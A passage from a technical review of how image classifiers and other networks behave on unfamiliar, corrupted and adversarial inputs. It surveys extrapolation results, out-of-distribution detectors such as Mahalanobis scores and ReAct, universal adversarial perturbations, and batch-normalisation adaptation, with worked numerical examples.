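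In ordinary finite networks, predictions become linear sooner than this might suggest. Xu and colleagues trained networks on simple non-linear functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, and followed the predictions outwards from the edge of the training range along 5,000 random directions for each. When they fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction, more than 96 per cent of the fits had an R² above 0.99. However, the inputs had only one, two or eight dimensions. R² measures how straight a line is, not how steep it is, and the theorem allows a slope of zero, so linear extrapolation doesn't by itself rule out constant predictions.

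Continuing in a straight line is wrong for most functions. A ReLU network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at the right-hand edge, so Rocha and colleagues estimate that it continues as roughly 6x − 9. That gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 171 at x = 30, where the true value is 900. If the true function is linear, growth is correct. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network then learns the function everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from the origin. When they held one input dimension fixed during training, the errors outside the training range became much larger.

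Other activation functions give different results. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, and the network's output also levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Neither value is close to 3, the OCS for this task, or to 9, the true value at the edge of the training range. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) includes a proposition that the outputs of networks with sigmoid or tanh units converge exponentially to a constant as they approach the border of the training domain. However, the output of the network fitted to x² more than doubled beyond the border before it flattened.

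The behaviour of a single unit is a poor guide to that of a whole network. A unit that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, grows on one side and goes to zero on the other. In the GELU network that Rocha and colleagues trained, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some units grew on each side. The network's output therefore rose in both directions, to about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

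### Testing the reconciliation

Rocha and colleagues reconcile growth with the OCS by arguing that they occur in different settings, with outputs approaching a constant when they are bounded, the network uses normalization, or inputs have many dimensions. They also regard the two behaviours as the same shortcoming, because neither extending a straight line nor predicting the training average reproduces the function that generated the data. That may be true, but almost any error would fit such a broad category. The list of settings is more useful, though the evidence supports some of them better than others.

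Bounded outputs explain the least, because a bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for the fallback to the OCS. Softmax probabilities can't exceed one, but the logits still grow, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues predicts that a softmax classifier will become certain of a single class, which is about as far from the OCS as a probability distribution can get. The Gaussian and reward models of Kang and colleagues could output any number, and they still tended towards the OCS.

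Normalization matters more, but its effect depends on the kind. After training, batch normalization subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation. This is a fixed affine operation, so a ReLU network that contains it is still piecewise affine, and its outputs can still grow along a ray. Layer normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of the current activations, so doubling those activations leaves its output unchanged. In experiments by Ziomek and colleagues on three one-dimensional functions, networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with it soon levelled off, wherever in the network it was placed. Any limit on the outputs still depends on which solution gradient descent reaches, because Ziomek and colleagues show that no single limit holds for all networks with layer normalization that fit the training data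 as well as possible. Levelling off also differs from losing the signal, because a network can level off at a confident wrong answer. Kang and colleagues saw features shrink with or without normalization, so normalization can't be the cause of the shrinkage.

The number of input dimensions probably matters. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that in low dimensions, data far from the training set falls into regions of high confidence. By contrast, a small image classifier trained on three of the ten digits reliably gave low confidence to pictures of clothing. The analysis by Ziomek and colleagues also supports a role for dimension, but the large region in which they expect a nearly constant prediction covers only inputs of fairly small magnitude, so a long enough ray would leave it. They add that their proof of unlimited growth relies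 on training inputs that all have positive cosine similarity, meaning they point in broadly the same direction, and that this rarely happens in high dimensions. That is true of data centred on zero, but raw pixel values are never negative, so any two images with a bright pixel in common have positive similarity. Growth can still occur in practice in high dimensions, since the networks that Hein and colleagues drove to 99.9 per cent confidence took images of several hundred to about 3,000 numbers.

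Real shifts don't scale an input without limit. A sketch, a blurred photograph or a picture of an unknown animal has pixels in the same range as the training images, and a uniform mid-grey picture turns white once its pixel values double. This limit is probably the best explanation for why ordinary image tests show so little of the runaway growth in the theorem. It doesn't settle what happens within the range, because the altered noise and the clipped images were both inside it and still produced near-certain predictions.

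### Two exceptions inside the image range

The two exceptions to the fallback that Kang and colleagues found also involve images within the normal range. In the first, they attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss depends on each pixel and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The attacked digits had a higher OOD score than clean ones, so the hypothesis predicts outputs closer to the OCS. Instead, the outputs were farther from it, and the activations were larger than those for clean digits in every layer.

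Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack makes the activations line up better with the weights. For example, the unit from the previous section, with weights of 4 and 0.1, outputs 12.4 for activations of (3, 4) and 16.3 for activations of (4, 3), which have the same length. Most changes to an image don't tend to turn activations towards the larger weight, but an attacker who follows the gradient can look for those that do.

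The attack's objective also favours confident mistakes. With ten equally common classes, the OCS has a cross-entropy loss of log 10, or about 2.3, while a network that gives the correct class a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. Erasing the digit would raise the loss only to about 2.3, so an attack that keeps raising it has to build up evidence for a wrong class. An attack that stops at the smallest change that causes an error may leave two classes almost tied, so adversarial images need not all produce confident mistakes.

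The second exception is impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. It is harder to explain because it isn't designed to exploit the network. In the model that estimates age from faces, blur shrank the activations in an internal layer, consistent with the fallback to the OCS, but impulse noise enlarged them and moved the predictions farther from the OCS. More noise had a larger effect. The predicted ages also went up.

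Kang and colleagues are not sure why the two corruptions differ, but they guess that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, so speckled skin raised its predictions. The rise in predicted age fits this guess well, because losing information alone should have moved the predictions towards the average age. But they didn't test the guess by intervening on the model. Impulse noise also adds many sharp edges, which could strengthen activations in general and raise the predicted age as a side effect. To separate these explanations, one could find the activations that respond to real wrinkles in clean photographs, hold them at their normal level, and see whether the noise still raises the predicted age.

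### Removing features and supplying them

Whether outputs grow or shrink seems to depend on whether the perturbation adds or removes features that the network uses. Blur removes fine detail, and a sketch removes colour and most texture, so less of what the weights respond to reaches the later layers. An attack adds features of a wrong class, and impulse noise may add something that resembles wrinkles. Universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to many different images, also add their own content. Scaling an image along a ray amplifies the features it already has.

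On this account, a perturbation can strengthen or weaken the signal, depending on what the network learned to use. Experiments by Kang and colleagues fit this account. Adding noise to CIFAR10 photographs weakened the signal in a network that classifies objects, while impulse noise strengthened it in a network that estimates age. The comparison is loose, since the networks, the images and possibly the types of noise differed.

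The explanation would be circular if "supplying features" meant only "making activations larger". To test it, researchers would have to identify the relevant features on clean images first, then predict which way a new corruption will push the output. They could train two models on the same faces, one to estimate age and the other to estimate head direction. If the wrinkle explanation is right, impulse noise should strengthen the age signal and weaken the head direction signal.

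Such a test would need to measure confidence and activation size separately, because supplied features can also conflict. If a double exposure of a cat and a dog contributes 6 to both the cat and dog logits and 0 to a third, softmax gives the cat and the dog just under 50 per cent each. The logits are larger overall than for either animal alone, but the network's confidence is about half as high.

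## What unfamiliar inputs have in common inside the network

Confidence and feature norm each reduce a whole layer to one number. Researchers who build detectors for OOD inputs have looked at the activations in more detail, usually in the penultimate layer, whose output the last layer turns into logits. They report that unfamiliar images produce low norms, missing features, a few units with very high activations, activity that doesn't affect the next layer's output, and activation values or combinations of values that are rare in training. Some of these findings seem to contradict each other.

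Most of the evidence comes from how well detectors work, which researchers measure in two ways. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a more abnormal score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones, so lower is better.

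### Weaker activations

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR10 classes and counted how many penultimate units activated above 1. Images from the six known classes activated about 10 units above that level, and images from the other four classes only about 6. Unfamiliar images therefore seem to have a lower norm because many units respond more weakly, not because one unit switches off. Dietterich and Guyer cite earlier work that found lower norms in two other small networks, one of which learned without class labels.

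The pattern of smaller feature norms for unfamiliar inputs does not hold for all networks. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the evidence for it comes mostly from simple networks with very long training, and find that it fails for some large pretrained models. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) describe in *COSTARR* a successful detector, PostMax, that relies on the opposite pattern. PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature norm, which helps if unknown images have larger norms than known ones. They conclude that neither pattern is consistent, partly because some known classes have smaller norms than unknown images and others have larger ones. So even new classes do not consistently produce a low norm, and some adversarial inputs raise it.

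### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer propose the familiarity hypothesis to explain why a low maximum logit is often a good sign of a new class. Under this hypothesis, the score works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A classifier learns to respond to patterns that help it tell its training classes apart. A new kind of object has fewer of these patterns, so they add less to every logit.

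To test this, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others. They then blurred the object but not the background in each known image and recorded how each unit's activity changed. Presence units become less active when the object is blurred, and absence units become more active. Either type can have a positive or negative weight for the predicted class, which makes four groups. For the new-class image with the lowest score, the table shows how much each group lowered the top logit compared with an average known image.

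| Type of unit | Weight for the predicted class | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Positive | 6.23 |
| Absence | Negative | 1.11 |
| Presence | Negative | 0.13 |
| Absence | Positive | 0.05 |

Presence units with positive weights account for 83 per cent of the total drop of 7.52. A low logit always comes from low contributions, so the third row is more informative. A unit that responded to something new in the image and counted against the class would appear there, and that group had almost no effect. Over all 857 new-class images, presence units with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

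However, the new-class images with the highest scores activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known image did, so the classifier did not give them low logits. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it the "familiarity trap" when new classes that closely resemble known ones get high confidence.

If the hypothesis is right, obscuring a familiar object should make it look like a new one to the network. Dietterich and Guyer found that the maximum logit separated sharp known objects from new ones with an AUROC of 0.67, but this fell to 0.54 when they blurred the known objects. The score could therefore hardly distinguish a corrupted familiar object from an unfamiliar one, which is the kind of shared outcome that lost signal would produce.

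They also predicted that more varied training would improve detection by teaching the network more specific features. They tested this on CIFAR100 with ten known classes and ten new ones. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training set raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. New classes still activated fewer units than known ones, which is the pattern the detector relies on.

An attacker can add the features that unfamiliar inputs lack. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) attacked a network trained on 20 classes, where the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting new classes. Altering only the new-class images to raise their top logit, with no pixel changed by more than 0.07, reduced the AUROC to 0.01, so nearly every new image looked more familiar than the known ones. Making known images look new was harder,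 because an attacker has to remove the evidence for every class instead of adding evidence for just one. A single-step attack could push the median top logit of new images above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but it could not push the median for known images below the 1st percentile.

### A few very high units

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) averaged the activation of each unit in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 over many images. The averages were nearly the same from unit to unit for ImageNet, the network's training data, but varied much more for unfamiliar datasets, with a few sharp peaks. The same skew appeared in four unfamiliar datasets, of living things, scenes, places and textures, and in random noise. This finding at first seems to contradict the weaker activations.

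An image can produce a few very high activations and still have a low norm. Suppose a familiar image gives each of 100 units an activation of 1, for a norm of 10. An unfamiliar image gives 95 of those units an activation of 0.3 and the other five an activation of 3. Its norm is about 7.3, although those five units are three times as active as they were for the familiar image. If a class has weights of 1 on those five units and 0 on the rest, its logit is 15 for the unfamiliar image and 5 for the familiar one. An image can therefore have weaker activations overall and still get a confident prediction.

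Sun and colleagues tested whether the peaks matter by capping every activation at the same value. In the example, a cap of 1 would bring the unfamiliar image's logit back to 5 and leave the familiar image's unchanged. In the real network, they set the cap at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images. They then scored each image by its energy, which combines all the logits into one number. Average FPR95 fell from 58.4 to 31.4 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.1 to 73.8 per cent. On MobileNet, a smaller network, the cap reduced FPR95 from 62.4 to 45.0 per cent.

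This intervention shows that high activations help unfamiliar images pass as familiar. It does not show that the same units are high each time, because the cap applies to every unit. In their mathematical model of the effect, Sun and colleagues give each OOD dataset its own set of unit averages. The datasets share a skewed distribution, but different units could produce the skew in each.

The averaging may also exaggerate the contrast. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a unit that responds strongly to only one of them barely raises the overall average. A collection of plant photographs would keep activating the same plant-related units, and the noise images are also much alike. Plotting the averages for a single known class would test this explanation, since they might have sharp peaks too.

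### Activity that the next layer ignores

Unfamiliar inputs can also produce activity that doesn't affect the output. The null space of a weight matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero. For example, a unit with weights of 1 and −1 outputs 0 for activations of (3, 3) and for (0, 0). *NECO* (2023) splits a feature vector into a part that the last layer uses and a part in that layer's null space. The second part doesn't affect the logits, but a detector can still use it.

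In *Don't forget the nullspace!* (2023), Idnani, Madan and colleagues argue that this is one way classifiers fail on new kinds of images. They trained networks on five datasets, including rotated digits and mixtures of photographs and drawings, and found that images from a new domain tended to fall in the null space of the features learned in training. Keeping only the directions that gave the best training accuracy improved performance on the new domains. Removing a component exactly in the null space would not affect the next layer, so the improvement suggests that some of the removed directions had a weak but harmful effect. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar activations tend not to lie along the directions that a layer's weights stretch most.

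Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split activations by how much they contribute to the classifier's output. They found that the components with the least influence were better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This complicates a purely familiarity-based account, because the network may represent something unusual about an image with little effect on its output.

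Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis is that a classifier needs small weights to stop one class's features from interfering with another's, but that these weights also hide evidence that an input is unknown. Suppose a class has weights of 2 and 0.01 on two features. A typical known image with activations of (4, 0) gets a logit of 8, and an unknown image with activations of (4, 50) gets 8.5. The unknown image's second activation is far outside the normal range, yet its higher logit makes it look slightly more familiar.

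Their detector, COSTARR, measures how similar an input's activations are to the averages for the predicted class, both before and after the activations are multiplied by that class's weights. It then multiplies this similarity by a rescaled top logit. For one ImageNet class, they compared 40 known images with the unknown images that the network had most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unknown ones, but the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. This example covers only one class, but they also report better detection than earlier methods across five network architectures.

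Activation-based detectors cannot use features that the network never encoded. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) argue in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* that familiarity scores consistently miss such features, and they look for them in the input instead. They use B-cos networks, whose computation on any one image is equivalent to a single linear transformation that shows which parts of the image the network used. They measure novelty as one minus the cosine between this transformation and the image, so it increases when the network explains less of the image. Adding this score to a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40 per cent on difficult benchmarks compared with the best earlier method.

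These results limit the familiarity hypothesis more than they refute it. Dietterich and Guyer proposed the hypothesis to explain why the maximum logit works, and their experiment supports it for the network they tested. The experiment doesn't rule out that unfamiliar inputs leave other traces in the activations.

### Rare values and rare combinations

An activation can be abnormal without being especially high or low. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that checks how often each unit takes similar values on the training data. It multiplies the unit's activation by a gradient that reflects the unit's influence on the prediction, then squashes the result to between 0 and 1. If values near this one have density κ in the training data, the unit's coverage is min(κ, r)/r, where r is the density that counts as full coverage. With r at 0.5, a density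 of 0.2 gives a coverage of 0.4, and any density above 0.5 gives 1. The detector averages coverage over the units in each layer and adds up the averages of several layers. A low total means that many units have values that rarely occurred in training.

This measure partly depends on the network's confidence. The gradient is zero when the network gives every class the same probability, so low confidence moves all the units towards the same value. Many units can therefore show unusual coverage without each responding separately to the disturbance.

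Coverage is also measured one unit at a time, so it can miss a rare combination of ordinary values. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Activations of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally ordinary for each unit separately. But the two units nearly always rise and fall together, so the second pair is very unusual. A score has to account for correlations to detect this.

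### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score does so by measuring how far an activation vector is from the nearest class, relative to the normal spread of the activations. Lee and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a single method for detecting OOD inputs and adversarial attacks. As Müller and Hein describe it, one first computes the mean activation vector μ for each class, then a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The covariance matrix records how much each unit varies around its class mean and how the units vary together. For an input with activations z, the squared distance to a class is

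D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

and the smallest of these distances is the abnormality score. In the example with two correlated units, D² is about 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1).

The score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread, but Müller and Hein show that some networks violate this badly. One of them, SwinV2-B, had an FPR95 of 58.2 per cent on NINCO, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet. An older type of transformer had 31.3 per cent, despite being slightly less accurate on ImageNet. Feature norms in SwinV2-B varied widely both between and within classes, and images with small norms got low abnormality scores whether they were familiar or not.

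Because of this, even an almost blank image can pass as familiar. Suppose two classes have means of 10 and 2 on one unit, with a shared standard deviation of 2. An image that barely activates the unit, with a value of 1, is only half a standard deviation from the nearer class's mean. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images and got worse when they shortened them.

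The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its norm before computing the means and covariance, which leaves only its direction. This consistently improved the score across 44 ImageNet models, averaged over five OOD datasets. Direction therefore carries useful information about unfamiliar images even when the norm is misleading.

### Which detector works best

Dietterich and Guyer expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis score, because the Mahalanobis score gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the predicted class. The maximum logit did better in all five of their comparisons. On CIFAR10, for example, its AUROC was 0.883, compared with 0.597 for the Mahalanobis score. But they used only convolutional networks, and the result differs on other networks. The table shows AUROCs from Liu and colleagues for networks trained on CIFAR100 and ImageNet. The relative Mahalanobis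 score subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, and ASH removes many of the activations in a late layer.

| Detector | CIFAR100 network, handwritten digits | CIFAR100 network, photographs of places | ImageNet ResNet50, living things | ImageNet transformer, living things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ReAct | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
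| Mahalanobis | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ASH | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

Activation coverage had the best average on each of their benchmarks, but not the best result on every dataset. The last two columns use the same unfamiliar images, so the differences between them come from the network. ASH falls from the best of these five detectors to chance, while the Mahalanobis score rises from the worst to nearly the best. Sun and colleagues found a similar reversal between two convolutional networks. The FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score was 97 per cent on living things and 56 per cent on textures with ResNet50, but 62 and 92 per cent with MobileNet.

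Newer work has not produced a detector that is clearly best on every kind of shift. The normalised score of Müller and Hein is a strong candidate for pretrained ImageNet models, but its average covers unfamiliar images, not adversarial ones. *GradPCA* (2025) reports that which detectors succeed depends heavily on whether the network's features come from pretraining. The type of abnormality also matters. In the comparison by Sivaprasad and Fritz, PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.99 for small manufacturing defects but only 0.64 when the abnormal images showed other CIFAR100 classes. Their own combined method had 0.89 for the defects and 0.99 for the other classes.

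### Equal distances in different directions

A detector could catch every unfamiliar input even if the network responded to different kinds in different ways. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on familiar images. Blur moves the average activations to (3, 0), and a new class moves them to (0, 3). Both shifts have a Mahalanobis distance of 3, so a detector that uses this distance gives them the same score. But the shifts affect different units, and the cosine between them is 0. Resetting the first unit to its normal value would undo the shift from blur but not the one from the new class.

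A single linear detector trained on both blur and the new class can catch both even when their shifts have nothing in common. For example, a detector that adds the two activations gives 3 for each shift. A detector trained only on blur would learn to use the first unit and give the new class a score of 0, the same as an average familiar image. Measuring the cosine between the average shifts can reveal the difference, and so can the earlier safeguard of testing on a kind of perturbation left out of the training.

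A high cosine can mislead. If the average familiar activation is m and two perturbations each halve every activation, both shifts are −m/2 and their cosine is 1, even though the network has only lost signal. One should therefore also compute the cosine without the part of each shift that lies along m. A low cosine can mislead too. If a perturbation shifts the activations for half the images by (3, 0) and for the other half by (−3, 0), the average shift is zero, although the activations for every image have moved far. When units differ in variance or are correlated, then before computing the cosine one should rescale the activations so that their covariance matrix is the identity, as in the example.

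### Training on some kinds and testing on another

For the second test, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained linear detectors to separate images that a network classified correctly from four kinds of error: ordinary mistakes, OOD images, corrupted images and adversarial images. The detectors used the penultimate activations and the softmax probabilities, sorted by size. A single detector for all four kinds had an AUROC of 0.969 for a CIFAR10 network, 0.931 for a network trained on a small version of ImageNet, and 0.941 for a full ImageNet network. Detection failed mainly on images from an iterative gradient attack, which the networks misclassified with nearly 100 per cent confidence.

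For the CIFAR10 network, they then left one kind out of the detector's training and tested the detector on it. The table's last column gives their result for a much simpler detector that uses only the highest softmax probability and needs no training.

| Kind tested | AUROC when included in training | AUROC when left out | AUROC from the top probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign attack | 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.830 |
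| Corrupted images | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| House numbers (OOD) | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Ordinary mistakes | About the same | 0.863 | 0.930 |

The detector scores well above chance on all four kinds of input even when the kind being tested is left out of training, so something transfers between kinds. But it clearly beat the top probability alone only on the house numbers. It did about as well on the attack and the corrupted images, and worse on ordinary mistakes. Most of what transfers could therefore be lower confidence, which the detector could get directly from the softmax probabilities.

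Gorbett and Blanchard also trained detectors to tell the kinds of error apart. Detectors that used only the top probability were poor at separating attacked images from corrupted ones, with an AUROC of 0.68, while those that used all the features reached 0.98. These two kinds therefore look fairly similar in confidence but quite different in the activations, as one would expect if different internal causes led to a common outcome. Other pairs are less informative. CIFAR100 images show different objects from the corrupted CIFAR10 images, so a detector could separate them by content. The AUROC for separating ordinary mistakes from corrupted images was a perfect 1.0, which is suspiciously high because mild corruption barely changes a picture. Some other difference between the image files may have helped.

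Gorbett and Blanchard trained the detectors only on corrupted and adversarial images that the network misclassified. In a separate test, they could distinguish correctly classified corrupted images from the various kinds of error, with AUROCs of at least 0.956. The detectors may therefore respond more to signs of a wrong answer than to signs of a disturbance.

To test whether the activations hold information beyond the network's confidence, they selected errors that the CIFAR10 network had made with a probability above 0.99999, leaving out the repeated gradient attack. On these errors, the top probability was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51, but the full detector still reached 0.92. They do not report repeating the test that leaves out one kind of error on only these high-confidence errors. Doing so would show whether anything besides low confidence transfers from one kind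 of disturbance to another.

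## Whether adversarial and corrupted inputs fail in one way or many

A detector can catch several kinds of disturbed input even if different internal faults cause the errors. Since 2016, researchers have found single perturbations that fool a network on most images, and one repair method that helps with many corruptions. Both findings suggest a common failure. But a network trained to withstand one kind of perturbation often stays vulnerable to others, and sometimes becomes more vulnerable.

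### One perturbation for most images

An ordinary adversarial attack computes a new change for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single change v can fool a network on most images. Here v must be small (‖v‖ ≤ ξ) and must change the network's label for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and works through a set of images. If x + v still gets the same label as x, it finds the smallest extra change that moves x + v across the boundary to another label, and adds that change to v. If v is then too large, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v fools enough of the images.

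They ran the algorithm on 10,000 ImageNet images for each of six networks and tested the results on 50,000 other images. Each perturbation changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard for people to see. It changed the label of between 78 and 94 per cent of the test images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the label of more than 30 per cent.

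The direction of these perturbations matters much more than their size. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation about 4 per cent as long as a typical image fooled 85 per cent of the test images, while random vectors of the same length fooled only 10 per cent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial change for each of many images and found that most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. If the changes had pointed in unrelated directions, no fixed vector could have done much better than a random one. A random combination of the 100 strongest directions fooled nearly 38 per cent of new images.

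Different images have overlapping weak directions, but there are many such directions. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the images, they got five different universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. They also trained VGG-F for five more rounds on images altered using a set of ten such perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2 per cent of images, down from 93.7 per cent, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement. This also points to more than one weak direction, because a single one would have been easier to remove.

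Several networks share some of these directions. A universal perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on at least 53 per cent of images. Other attacks are more specific to one network. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked networks that predict activity in the human visual cortex. Small changes tailored to one image and one standard network often failed on other networks that predicted the brain data equally well. Changes computed on networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training) transferred better to other networks.

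### Dominant labels

Universal perturbations also tend to produce the same few wrong answers. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one label to another if the perturbation changed most images of the first class to the second label. The labels fell into separate groups, and in each group most arrows pointed to a single dominant label. The researchers suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so many images are close to one of these regions. They do not report what share of images ended up with these labels.

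This is a different outcome from the fallback to the OCS, which would favour none of ImageNet's classes because they are about equally common.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, propose that a universal perturbation contains features of the label it produces. To test this, they gave VGG19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the logits using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists of logits rise and fall together across the classes and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

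They first tried the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one example, the logits for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those for one photograph and 0.19 with those for the other, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label. When they added moderate random noise to a photograph, the logits before and after still had a correlation of 0.91. But when they added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", the correlation with the original photograph's logits fell almost to zero, and the correlation with the perturbation's logits was higher. The photograph influenced the logits about as little as random noise normally does. A universal perturbation with no chosen target also dominated the photograph, though less strongly.

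Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found further support for this account. They cut universal perturbations into patches and tested each one separately. The most effective patches were the easiest for people to recognise as the target class, such as patterns resembling dog or bird heads. Universal perturbations still had some effect after being moved across the image, as one would expect of a picture of an object, whereas perturbations tailored to a single image stopped working if they were moved by more than eight pixels.

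Image-specific attacks seem to work differently. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the logits for an attacked image correlated only weakly with those for the perturbation alone. The perturbation formed features of the wrong class only when combined with the image it was made for.

Park and colleagues compared image-specific and universal perturbations by training new networks on images with random labels. They added a perturbation to each image aimed at its assigned label, so only the perturbation connected the image to that label. They then tested the networks on normal images from ten classes, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Networks trained with image-specific perturbations reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, so these perturbations contain fine patterns that help to predict the class. Networks trained with universal perturbations reached only 23.2 per cent. Accuracy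 fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 57.1 per cent for two images to 34.3 per cent for 16 and 21.8 per cent for 32.

Even two types of adversarial attack on the same kind of network can therefore rely on its features in different ways. They may share only the ordinary process of classification. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a finding by Jetley and colleagues that the directions in image space that give networks their high accuracy are the same ones that make them vulnerable. This would be a common pathway only in a trivial sense, because blocking those directions would also damage normal classification.

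### Favoured labels under corruption

Networks also tend to sort corrupted images into a small number of categories. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reported that three networks increasingly favoured a few categories as noise became stronger. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to 12 kinds of image manipulation. Human observers spread their answers roughly equally across 16 categories even when the images were hard to recognise, while three well-known networks became more biased towards certain categories.

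The favoured category depended on the distortion. ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle" under strong uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. It favoured "dog" and "bird" under phase noise, which scrambles the positions of patterns in the image.

The OCS instead predicts that the networks will answer "dog". The networks had learned 1,000 narrow classes, and Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of the classes in each of the 16 categories. If every narrow class had the same probability, "dog" would always win, because it includes more than a hundred breeds. The result for phase noise partly fits this prediction, but the result for uniform noise does not. Uniform noise may supply texture that the networks have learned to associate with bottles, much as impulse noise may have supplied wrinkles to the network that estimates age.

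### Resetting the activation statistics

The best evidence for a common failure under corruption comes from a simple repair. Corruption changes the mean and spread of a network's activations, so the values that batch normalization stored during training no longer fit. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced them with values computed from the corrupted images. The method needs no labels and leaves the network's weights unchanged. If only a few corrupted images are available, it combines the old and new means,

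μ̄ = (N μₛ + n μₜ)/(N + n),

where μₛ is the stored mean, μₜ is the mean over n corrupted images, and N determines how much weight the stored mean gets. It combines the variances in the same way.

This raised a ResNet50's accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent. The network gets about 76 per cent right on clean images, so the method recovered just under a third of the accuracy lost to corruption. With only eight images at a time, it reached 48.6 per cent. It also helped consistently across 25 network architectures. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported a similar gain, from 39.2 to 48.7 per cent, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*.

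Resetting the statistics is close to the earlier idea of testing whether rescaling shrunken activations fixes the problem, and it fixes part of it. As Schneider and colleagues conclude, corrupted images must still produce useful features, because new means and variances could not restore information that the corruption had destroyed. They did not measure whether the outputs were also close to the OCS before the reset.

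The same method works on many corruptions, but each corruption needs its own statistics. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 2 on clean images, 1 on foggy images and 3 on noisy images. Using a mean of 1 for fog and 3 for noise corrects both shifts. Pooling the foggy and noisy images gives a mean of 2, which corrects neither. If fog and noise both lowered the mean to 1, the pooled mean would work for both.

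Schneider and colleagues ran this control by mixing all the corruptions before computing the statistics. The table shows a ResNet50's error rates on this mixture and on several other test sets.

| Test images | Error with stored statistics (%) | Error with new statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One corruption and severity at a time | 60.8 | 49.3 |
| Corruptions and severities mixed | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Artistic renditions | 63.8 | 59.9 |
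| ObjectNet, object photographs with varied shifts | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet-A, unaltered photographs that such networks misclassify | Above 99 | Above 99 |

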